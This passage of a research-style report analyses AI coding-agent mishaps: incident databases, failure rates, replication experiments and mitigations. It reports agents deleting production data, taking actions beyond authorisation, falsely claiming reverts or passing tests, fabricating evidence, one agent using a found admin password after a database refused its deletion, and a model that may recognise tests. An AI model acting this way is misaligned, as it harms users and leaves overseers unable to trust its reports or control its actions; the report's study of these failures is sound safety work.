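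| Tang and colleagues | A breakdown visible in a session log | 16,118 | 11 with damage that was hard to reverse (0.07%) |

Adding the collections' entries together would count some events more than once. Two of the collections rely heavily on GitHub issues, many of them about Claude Code, and several researchers have used the same event, the deletion of SaaStr's database.

### Why the share of serious cases varies so much

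The shares in the last column range from 60% to 0.07%. They measure different things, but that alone can't explain so wide a range, which also depends on how incidents get into each collection. A developer may well file a GitHub issue after losing a day's work, but almost certainly won't when an agent mistypes a path and corrects it a second later. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers lean towards severe failures. Their 60% is therefore a share of reported failures, and the share among all failures is probably much lower.

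The session logs include many of the duller failures. In 38% of the misalignments, the agent broke an explicit rule from the developer. It misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and wrote faulty code in 18%. One episode can fall into several categories. Only 2.9% were what Tang and colleagues call operational execution errors, such as malformed commands or wrong file paths.

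That small figure is a poor measure of how often agents do damage, because a correctly typed command to delete something the developer had told the agent to keep counts as a broken rule. Outcomes are a better measure. About 90.5% of misalignments led only to extra work and lost trust for the developer, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was harder to reverse in 11 cases, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work, and in another, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation.

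However, a few labeling errors could greatly change the count of 11. When Tang and colleagues tested the model's severity labels, only 64 of 100 matched the label human experts had agreed on. The model classed 1,361 episodes as easily reversible damage. If just 1% of those were actually hard to reverse, the count of 11 would more than double.

The logs also leave out some of the sessions that matter most. Tang and colleagues note that private projects and work inside companies are underrepresented, which is where an agent is most likely to have access to a valuable live system. A developer whose agent has wiped a customer's data might also prefer not to publish the log. And because the study counts a misalignment only when a developer objects, it provides little evidence about agents that run unattended.

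The registry's 24% share of harm depends largely on the mix of sources. Among all 487 records, 199 are flaws that researchers or companies disclosed responsibly and 86 are research demonstrations. Real harm occurred in 5 of those 285 records, in 92 of the 110 attacks or attempted attacks on systems in use, and in 87 of the 92 safety failures without an attacker. A collector who found more demonstrations would get a lower share of harm even if agents had become no safer. Leaving out the website that contributed the most records raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

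The 92 safety failures are the closest match to mishaps, but most don't involve a generative agent. In 44, the system that acted was not generative AI, and the category includes physical machines that lost control. A generative agent acted in only 38, of which 34 did real harm. The registry therefore has about three dozen relevant mishaps from nearly five years, despite a search of 17 kinds of source.

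Zhong and colleagues' figures on recovery need similar care. Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 39% involved deletion, 44% involved overwriting or other changes to files, and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, victims lost everything in 23% of cases and part of it in 17%. They recovered with considerable effort in 29% and easily in 31%. Leaks raise the share of permanent losses because nobody can undo them. Reporting probably raises it too, since people are less likely to report a deleted file they can restore with one command. The reports show that permanent loss happens often enough to take seriously, but the combined 40% is likely too high as an estimate for all the files that agents delete.

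### Harm and autonomy

In the registry, 8% of records about agents that needed approval for important actions involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. It would be easy to conclude that human approval prevents most harm. Kumar and colleagues reject that reading, and their detailed counts show why:

| How the event became public | Approval required: harm / records | Fully autonomous: harm / records |
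|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt on a system in use | 1 / 1 | 17 / 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 1 / 1 | 13 / 16 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 0 / 13 | 1 / 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 / 10 | 1 / 6 |
| All | 2 / 25 (8%) | 32 / 59 (54%) |

Nearly all the records about agents that needed approval describe flaws or demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone, whatever the agent's autonomy. More than half the records about fully autonomous agents describe attacks or accidents, which nearly always do harm because that is how people hear of them. Within each type of record, there is little sign that harm varies with autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the share of records involving harm for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of disclosures, they got 41% for agents that needed approval and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

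This doesn't show that approval is useless. When a person refuses a dangerous command, there is usually nothing to report. Approval could prevent 99% of accidents, and nearly all of the few that got through would still be harmful. We can't tell from the registry whether approval prevents that many accidents or none.

Al Hasan and Biswas are less cautious. They conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with an agent's autonomy, partly because bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the reported failures. But developers may give agents those tasks most often. The two also acknowledge that they cannot estimate the chance of failure for any type of task, which undercuts their conclusion. It is still plausible on other grounds that an agent with permission to change things does more damage than one that only reads.

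### The missing denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of sessions. Collections of reports supply part of the top number and none of the bottom one. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out, a raw count of incidents mixes how much people use AI, how often it does harm and how readily people report the harm. In simple form:

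**reports = sessions × failure rate × share of failures reported**

Suppose a researcher finds 100 reports of agents deleting something important. Each row below, using invented numbers, would produce them:

| Sessions | Failure rate | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
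| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 | All | 100 |

The failure rates differ by a factor of 10,000, and the researcher could not tell from the 100 reports which row is right. In the second row, agents destroy something important a million times, and almost none of these failures are reported. In the third, agents are extremely reliable and every failure becomes public. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two powers of ten, and here it spans four. If all the reports are true, they do establish a minimum of 100 failures.

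A rising number of reports is also poor evidence that agents are getting worse, because use may be rising too. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 47 labelled failures in June 2025, 100 in July and 182 in August. Yet Tang and colleagues found that misalignments became less frequent, relative to the number of messages developers sent, between February 2025 and April 2026. Both findings could be right if use grew faster than reliability improved, though they are only roughly comparable because the two studies define failure differently.

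Because Tang and colleagues know how many sessions they examined, they can calculate a rate of one hard-to-reverse case per 1,900 sessions. At that rate, 100 million sessions a year would produce over 50,000 such cases, but the public collections contain only hundreds of reports. The logged sessions are probably unrepresentative, and people probably report only a tiny fraction of the damage. Many of the 50,000 cases would be small losses, like an afternoon of unsaved work.

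Entries also differ in how many failures they cover, so the number of entries is not the number of failures. The registry gives an attack campaign one record, however many victims it had. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on chatbots and self-harm, they found 12 matching database entries for 2025. They estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some entries combined many conversations.

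### Dramatic stories and silent companies

News-based databases tend to contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or scattered harms, according to Mengesha and colleagues. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents, citing Summer Yue's deleted emails and the SaaStr database as examples of incidents that become public. Both had a clear victim and made a dramatic story. An agent that slightly corrupts a customer list every week gives reporters no such story, and its owner may not have noticed the damage. Even in Zhong and colleagues' collection of public reports, about 10% of the users whose awareness of the harm was known discovered it only later.

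Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about incidents, since a public account could worry customers or invite a lawsuit. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with the filings that companies make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In those filings, the companies that provided or used the AI had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Secrecy may not explain all of this gap, because the filings only have to cover what a reasonable investor would consider important. A large company could lose a database for a day without having to report it, and small private companies like PocketOS don't make such filings.

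When a mishap does become public, outsiders rarely get the agent's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that incident reporting relies on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a voluntary framework under which participating companies would disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026).

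These biases matter less for very large losses. A company can keep a deleted test table secret indefinitely, but a $1 billion loss would usually involve many customers, and a listed company would almost certainly have to tell its investors. The absence of any such loss from the public record is therefore better evidence than a count of small mishaps. However, the record may still omit an agent's role, because a company might admit to an outage without mentioning that an agent started it. Amazon's December interruption became news only because four unnamed people talked to a newspaper.

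### Why reports seldom give a loss in dollars

Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for the size of the financial loss, but they left it out of the analysis because too few sources reported it. Too few sources also reported whether the damage was reversible. The agent's tool access is unknown in all 487 records, so the registry also can't show how much an agent could have destroyed.

Al Hasan and Biswas identified financial loss in 48 of the 547 failures they collected, but their five-point severity scale doesn't give a total for those losses. They attribute most of the losses to agents that set up oversized cloud services, yet they count only two failures of that type, one of which is the $2,400 Azure bill. It isn't clear what the other financial losses were, or whether any exceeded $2,400.

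Part of the reason is that someone who files a GitHub issue wants the developers to fix a fault, and the price of the damage doesn't help them do it. The writer may not know the price anyway, since people often post, as Crane did, before they know whether the data can be recovered. Much of the loss is also working time, for which nobody sends a bill. Unexpected cloud charges are the main exception, so they may well make up a larger share of the known dollar losses than of the actual losses.

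## Agents that misreport what they did

An agent usually ends a task with a short message about what it did, and many users read nothing else. That message can be wrong in at least four ways:

- *Unnoticed damage.* The agent destroys something, but nothing it reads afterwards shows the loss, so the message leaves it out.
- *Unchecked success.* The agent reports that the work is finished, or that a test passed, without having checked.
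- *False recovery claims.* The agent makes a false statement about what it has undone or what the user can still undo.
- *Invented motives.* When the user asks why it did the damage, the agent apologises and gives a reason that it has no good way of knowing.

### Damage the agent doesn't notice

A model gets information about the computer only from the text its tools return, and many destructive commands print nothing when they succeed. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

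In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was clear, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised. In the remaining 11% it gave a false account, such as claiming to have fixed every bug when it had fixed none, or making up recovery steps.

The 68% may be too high for ordinary mishaps, because about a quarter of the cases behind these figures are demonstrated attacks, and a researcher who demonstrates an attack generally wants the agent not to notice. It could also be too low, because nobody reports a mishap that neither the agent nor the user notices.

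Agents probably often fail to report damage because they don't see what their commands changed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows the agent which files each command changed. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using it noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task.

### Success without a check

Al Hasan and Biswas use three labels for false accounts in their 547 reported failures:

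| Label | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A claim to have done or investigated something, with no evidence of it | 86 |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 |
| False assurance | A confident presentation of flawed or unverified work | 50 |

In one case of false assurance, an agent described code as ready for production although it contained 16 serious security flaws. A failure can have several labels, so the number of failures with at least one label for misreporting is between 86 and 189, or 16% to 35%. Tang and colleagues' figure of 23% for misreported work falls within that range. The two studies define failures differently, but both suggest that agents' failures often include false accounts of their work.

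Jason Lemkin, whose database Replit's agent deleted, also reported that the agent had made up data and test reports, which hid bugs in his app. The evidence is mainly his own posts. Developers often fill unfinished apps with invented sample data, so made-up rows could be a normal placeholder or a serious problem, depending on whether the agent said they were invented.

### False statements about recovery

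Replit's agent incorrectly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. According to Fortune, he thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the rollback function was part of Replit's platform, and a model that has no description of a function may still give a confident answer about it.

A developer's report from September 2025, filed on GitHub as issue 8549, describes the opposite error. The developer had told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service by adding new code and not to modify existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed that it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, a command that lists changes, showed none, but the changes were still there.

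The developer lost several hours, only partly because of the false claim. The agent had also added a software library without checking that it worked on the hosting platform, which crashed the live system and forced an emergency rollback.

### What a confession is worth

After the deletion, Replit's agent wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part." Fortune reported that it had "admitted" to panicking. PocketOS's agent listed the rules it had broken when it deleted the company's database, and the founder said in the title of his post that it had confessed in writing.

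The model writes such a confession from the text of the conversation, with no separate memory of the computation that picked the command. A different model, given the same conversation and told that it was the agent, could write much the same confession without having deleted anything. An angry question also makes an apology likely, whatever caused the deletion.

Some statements in a confession can be checked. Replit's agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building the app for little more than a week. The contact records may have taken longer to collect. PocketOS's list is more reliable in one respect, because the rules and the deletion request were both on record and can be compared without knowing the agent's motives. The list is decent evidence that the agent broke the rules, but it doesn't explain why.

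Other explanations are plainly invented. One agent in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection excused a skipped step by saying it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it doesn't have. An agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection said it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules. That is more plausible, but it is also what a person would say, and the model may be imitating the many human excuses in its training data.

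Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model often says it cannot introspect reliably. That statement is also a self-report, so it has the same weakness, although it is consistent with the argument above.

The commands and their output are much better evidence of what happened than the agent's own account. The best available evidence of why the agent acted is usually the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, known as its chain of thought, though this can be incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

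An apology is also a poor guide to what the agent will do next, because apologising doesn't change the model, whereas a person who apologises may have learned something. A new session starts without any record of the apology unless someone saves a note.

### Missing reports in a database experiment

User reports can't show how often agents give a false account of what they did. In a November 2026 experiment that avoids this problem, Kaya and colleagues had small language models work on test databases. They compared each database before and after, so they knew what had changed regardless of what the agent reported.

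The agents did damage in 739 of the main trials. In 123 of these they wrote no report, in all but one case because they had used up their 15 turns. An automatic check flagged 49 of the 616 written reports for omitting or denying the change. The researchers read all 49 and found that 23 were accurate, leaving 26 inaccurate reports (4.2% of the 616). Altogether, 149 of the 739 damaging trials (20.2%) ended without an accurate report.

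Both percentages are lower bounds, because the check passed any report that contained the changed object's name and nobody reread the reports that passed. Before the experiment, Kaya and colleagues predicted that the share without a usable account would be clearly above 25%. It was 23.3% on the measure they had fixed in advance, so the prediction failed.

Most of the problem was therefore that agents said nothing. Commercial agents can make hundreds of tool calls in a turn, so they probably run out of calls less often, though a crash or an impatient user can end a session just as abruptly. Agents may have been following instructions in some of the 26 bad reports, since one task included a planted note that told AI assistants to delete orders and not mention it.

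An agent can also behave badly and report it accurately. In another trial, the database rejected an agent's request to delete a table. The agent tried four times to log in under guessed identities and failed each time. It then found an administrator's password in another table, used it to delete the first table, and plainly reported having done so.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI tested how often its models make misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, such as claiming to have completed or verified something when they hadn't. In a simpler test, it gave the model a task that needed a search tool, made the tool unavailable, and recorded whether the model admitted this. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools and had another model flag misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had the models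 label data in a simulated research project.

*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, quotes Anthropic's system card for the rate at which Anthropic's models write dishonest summaries of coding work.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements after coding tasks, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |
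| Failure to mention the missing search tool, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |
| Tasks with a low-severity flag of any kind, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.46% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.62% |
| Falsified data labels, Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36 of 100 runs | GPT-6 Astra: 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work, Digital Applied | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |

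Newer models do better in every row, often by a wide margin. But the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose coding tasks that provoke dishonesty and left out the standing instructions that normally discourage it. The 65.2% rate presumably also comes from a test designed to provoke dishonesty.

The replayed tasks are closest to real work, but the behaviour flagged in them includes far more than false reports. OpenAI lists overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical low-severity misbehaviour, so false reports probably make up a good part of the 13.62%. Part of the improvement may not be real, because the flagging relied on the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less.

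Doing well on one test of honesty doesn't guarantee honesty in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a perfect score on a test of whether the model, given faulty data and faulty processing code, passes on the resulting numbers without comment. Two months later, Anthropic found a "surprising number" of cases in which the newer Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

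### How a false account makes a loss larger

Late discovery can make a recoverable loss permanent. The database system ClickHouse lets users restore a deleted table with one command, but by default only for 480 seconds. A user who trusts an agent's misleading summary may not learn of the deletion in time. Railway allows 48 hours for deletions made on its website, but even then, a table that nobody needs until the end of the month might not be missed until the window has closed.

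A false account can also lead to the wrong repair. If an agent says that recovery is impossible, the owner may start rebuilding by hand or overwrite the files that a recovery would need. If it says that it has reverted a change, the owner looks for the fault elsewhere. If it names the wrong table, the owner may restore an old copy over good data and lose everything entered since. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to find what needs restoring by comparing the database before and after, rather than relying on the agent's report.

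In the formula for expected loss, a false account raises the share not recovered but not the value within reach. False accounts had little effect in the best-known cases: Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and PocketOS's agent correctly stated that it had deleted the volume. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the time of noticing is known. A sudden loss of $1 billion would be obvious within minutes whatever the agent wrote, so false accounts matter more for damage that builds up slowly.

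### Whether to call it deception

In ordinary use, deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you know is false. Al Hasan and Biswas state that their label "Deception" describes the output and makes no claim about the model's intent. Zhong and colleagues write that agents in the 11% group "actively" lie, which users' reports cannot establish. A false statement by an agent could come from a guess, a lost piece of the conversation or an attempt to mislead, and it would read the same to the user.

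Logs could narrow down the explanation. If they show that the agent in issue 8549 ran `git diff`, received a list of changes and then wrote that there were none, ignorance would be a poor explanation, because it had just read the correct answer. If they show that it never ran the command, it made up the result. That is still bad, but it doesn't require any aim beyond producing a reply that looks finished.

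Apollo's test is better evidence of something like deception. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs when the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, compared with about 34 expected at its usual rate. Random slips wouldn't disappear like that, although a warning might make the model more careful. In some follow-up conversations, Astra also repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

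Apollo gives the low rates little weight because Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. The fall from 36% to 0.17% is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent, easily caught falsifications look rather like Goertzel's sordid stumble. Astra's low rate could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem or that the model has become better at recognising when someone is checking. The second explanation is closer to what Bostrom feared.

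## Why agents on ordinary tasks do damage

An agent's explanation of a deletion is poor evidence of the cause, and its logs seldom become public. Researchers can instead rebuild the situation and see whether other agents make the same mistake. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University published the results of such tests for 96 incidents. Of the harmful steps they could explain, most happened because the task called for them or because the agent didn't know what they would destroy.

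### Testing a report with a matched control

To say that a shared database caused a deletion is to say that agents delete data more often when the database is shared than when it isn't. Wang and colleagues break such a claim into five parts. For the deletion of SaaStr's database by Replit's agent, these are:

- the *task*, which is to fix a broken search in a demo app;
- the *environment*, a project under a code freeze;
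- the *hazard*, a set of automated tests that use the production database;
- the *action*, running the tests;
- the *harm*, the loss of 1,206 executives' records.

They then build two offline copies of the environment. One contains the hazard. The other is a *matched control*, which differs only in lacking the suspected cause, so here its tests use a temporary database. If *h* is the harm and *H* the hazard, the effect of the hazard on a model *M* is

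**τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]**

The *do* means that the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves. Comparing real projects would be less reliable, because people who let their tests use a live database may be careless in other ways too.

For the shared database, the estimated effect averages about 50 percentage points, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna wiped the records in none of 66 sessions, GPT-5.6-sol in none of three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Most of the wiped databases therefore probably came from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

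The agent at SaaStr apparently ran a command that restructures the database, rather than running the tests. The experiment is good evidence that sharing a database is dangerous, but it doesn't show how SaaStr lost its records.

Before testing any model, the researchers run two scripts on both the hazard copy and the control. A reckless script must cause the harm in the hazard copy and never in the control, and a careful script must cause none in either. After each session, a program checks the files and database rows for harm. The agents' final messages would have been unreliable evidence, since Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

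### Errors in the reports, and a lost television season

The researchers used AI agents to collect records of 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and to check each record against the most detailed source available. The agents confirmed 168 records without changes. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and the sources contradicted two. Nearly a third of the records therefore contained an error, though the agents that wrote the records may have introduced some of these errors.

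One of the two contradicted cases concerned a Swedish version of the reality competition *The Challenge*. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished season. According to the summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the agent had supposedly deleted everything beyond recovery, including hundreds of days of work.

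The broadcaster, TV4, first confirmed a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was a failed backup at the production company, Mastiff. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The raw footage survived, but the premiere moved from November to 2027.

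Headlines on both sides claimed more than the evidence supported. Tom's Hardware kept the agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, although the article reports TV4's finding. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, treated the denial as settling the matter, but Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* noted that the programme director had not ruled out all AI involvement. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

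"Human factor" could describe a person who gave an agent too much access, much as Amazon blamed user error for its December interruption. But "not AI" is hard to read that way, and the only evidence against it is anonymous, so the case shouldn't count as a mishap unless better evidence appears. Whether it counts matters for the record because the loss was large. At $800 a day, 500 days of work would cost $400,000 (level 5.6), ten times what the Lobstar Wilde transfer probably cost its owner.

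### How often current models repeated the mistake

Of the 244 incidents that passed the check, 199 involved a harmful action that the agent itself chose and that the researchers could in principle rebuild. They sorted these into 38 types, picked the one or two best-documented incidents of each type, and added others of the same types. AI agents then built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models ran each condition at least three times:

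| Model | Harm, all replications | Harm, replications without an attacker | Harm in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 0% |

The replications without an attacker are the ones that resemble mishaps. All five models did more harm in them than in replications of prompt injection, although for DeepSeek's model the difference was only one percentage point. Most of the real incidents that harmed somebody also had no attacker. Researchers who demonstrate weaknesses have instead mostly demonstrated prompt injection, which accounted for 76 of their 89 attacks.

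Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. They counted a replication if even one session caused harm, including sessions with models other than the five. The five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. Another 23 worked only with older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and 16 only after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a missing detail of the product. The 89% is decent evidence that the reported failures can happen as described, but the 53% is a better guide to current models.

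No model repeated the remaining 12 mishaps, which include versions of the deletions at DataTalks.Club and Amazon. GPT-5.6-luna also never repeated the loss of Summer Yue's emails in 30 extra sessions or the Lobstar Wilde transfer in 60. Newer models may have stopped making these mistakes. Wang and colleagues think most of the 12 did not recur because the public reports leave out what led up to the harmful command. That is plausible for DataTalks.Club, where the agent proposed the command only after hours of work on duplicate systems.

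One of the most repeatable mistakes involved Apple's iCloud, which can move a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. When users asked Anthropic's office agent Cowork to reorganise their documents, it copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. In the replication, Codex and Claude Code each did this in all three of their sessions, and neither lost a file in the controls. The two products did no harm in 54 sessions across nine other destructive situations, including the Replit one. With Replit's code freeze in place, both asked for permission.

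None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use, because every replication places a hazard on the path that an agent would normally take. The chance of a mistake in an ordinary session is roughly

**chance of a mistake = chance of meeting a hazard × chance of a mistake given the hazard**

and the experiment measures only the second factor. If one session in 10,000 contained such a hazard and agents failed a quarter of the time, there would be one mistake in 40,000 sessions. Nobody seems to have measured the first factor.

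The builds are another source of error. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the overall rate of harm was similar, at 11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33. But in 5 of the 11 cases, the incident recurred in one version and not the other. The totals are therefore more reliable than any single replication.

Differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. All five models caused harm in the same 18 replications. Dividing work among different models is therefore a weaker reason to think a large simultaneous failure is unlikely, because agents built on those models could fail together when they meet the same hazard. A better model may still help. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models.

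### Why the agents didn't stop

The researchers labelled the main cause of each of the 72 real incidents that harmed somebody. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder. In 21, it did roughly what its user asked but took a drastic step that would normally need someone's approval. Only 7 involved breaking an explicit rule. In Tang and colleagues' session logs, by contrast, broken rules were the most common complaint, which suggests that most broken rules do little damage.

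To find out why agents took the harmful step, the researchers restarted 208 harmful sessions from just before that step. They had the same model choose again five times, first with nothing changed and then with one edit at a time. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. At least one edit met this test in 118 sessions. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent hadn't seen the hazard.

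Agents acted despite a clear warning in 42 sessions, 37 of them with the Gemini or DeepSeek model. Only 14 sessions looked like slips that the model usually wouldn't repeat. Running the agent again, or having a second copy check its work, may not catch the error, because a second copy of the same model would often take the same step.

Agents sometimes did damage even after reading output that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero. This happened in 64 of 164 harmful sessions with the Claude and Gemini models. According to a model that reviewed the transcripts, no agent in the 164 sessions named the danger before acting.

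### Warnings and confirmation

The researchers also changed one element of the environment at a time and reran whole sessions. They used the situations in which each model had failed most often, so the starting rate is very high:

| Change | Sessions with harm, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| User repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
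| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Task names a safe method | 17% to 60% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

The last note, which in the Replit replication stated that the tests drop the production database, worked far better for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for some other models. With the note, Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 sessions. Providing a safe method without mentioning it in the task left the rate of harm at 67% to 100%.

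Someone has to know about the hazard to write such a warning, and a developer who knows that the tests drop the production database could give the tests their own database instead. Warnings are more promising where software can detect the danger itself. Prisma, for instance, could check whether a supposed scratch database already holds data before emptying it. The experiment shows that agents often respond to a good warning, but it doesn't show that anyone can supply one in time.

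Confirmation worked better. When a simulated user had to approve important actions, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. But this user approved only what the task required and never grew tired or careless, as a person can after approving many commands in a day. The 27 sessions probably cover only nine situations, with three runs of each. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of its 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 40% without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without.

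### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also do damage by taking on work that nobody requested. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action *overeager* if it changes something or reads sensitive data without the user's explicit or implied authorisation. In one test, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of four coding agents deleted the passwords.

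The main test has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, none involving an attacker. Overall, agents overstepped in 10.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, a program that stops to ask before continuing. The OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, which may lower its rate slightly, but hardly enough to explain the gap. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that searches for scenarios likely to provoke this behaviour, reports a higher rate of 19.5%.

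Every scenario contains a trap, so these aren't everyday rates either. The automatic scoring was also somewhat too strict. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged as overeager were harmless. The harmless ones were all of one type.

Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of a written statement of what the agent may touch. In 76 scenarios, removing the statement raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. GLM-4.6's rate rose from 0% to 17.1%, but the effect was only 2.6 percentage points in the main test, where the scenarios also varied in other ways.

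Repeating a rule helped much less in the replications by Wang and colleagues, where at least two thirds of sessions still ended in harm, probably because the agents in the two experiments lacked different information. An agent tidying a folder can see the files but needs to know which ones it may delete. An agent about to run tests may already know that it must not change the production database, but not realise that the tests will change it.

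## Did limited permissions and backups keep the harm small?

None of the mishaps so far comes close to a $1 billion disaster. Perhaps the agents' permissions limited how much damage they could do. If so, the same model on the same task should cause larger losses when it has wider permissions. Or perhaps somebody nearly always recovered the data or money, in which case the same mistake under the same permissions should cause smaller losses when there is a backup that the agent can't delete.

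If an agent makes a single destructive mistake, cutting the value it can reach from $1 million to $10,000 lowers the loss by two levels on the logarithmic scale, and so does a backup that restores 99% of the data. A small final loss could therefore be due to limited permissions or to backups. Separating their effects requires comparing cases that differ in only one of them, and such cases are seldom available among real mishaps.

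### Copies the agents couldn't delete

In the three best-documented database deletions, at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agent was able to delete the entire live database, and its instructions didn't stop it. Limited permissions did nothing to contain these losses, but recovery undid most of the damage. Kaya and colleagues point out that the data survived because a copy was stored where the agent couldn't reach it. Replit kept the copy behind its rollback function, AWS had one that only its own staff could see, and Railway had backups at another site.

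The agents had wide permissions, but even without any recovery, none of the three mishaps would have cost anywhere near $1 billion, because the databases belonged to small organisations and the systems were of modest value.

The recoveries also involved some luck, since neither Grigorev nor Crane could count on the copy that saved his data. Another Railway customer seems to have fared worse. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer wrote on Railway's support forum that they had deleted the wrong volume, which held production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post doesn't mention an agent, but the deletion went through the same programming interface as the one at PocketOS. When the customer asked whether Railway had its own backup, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

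Yet Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups even for customers who set up none, so a usable copy may well have existed. The thread ends with the employee's reply, and the customer could have recovered the data some other way. If the customer never recovered it, the two outcomes may have differed mainly because Crane's post spread widely and reached Railway's chief executive.

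### Refusals leave no story

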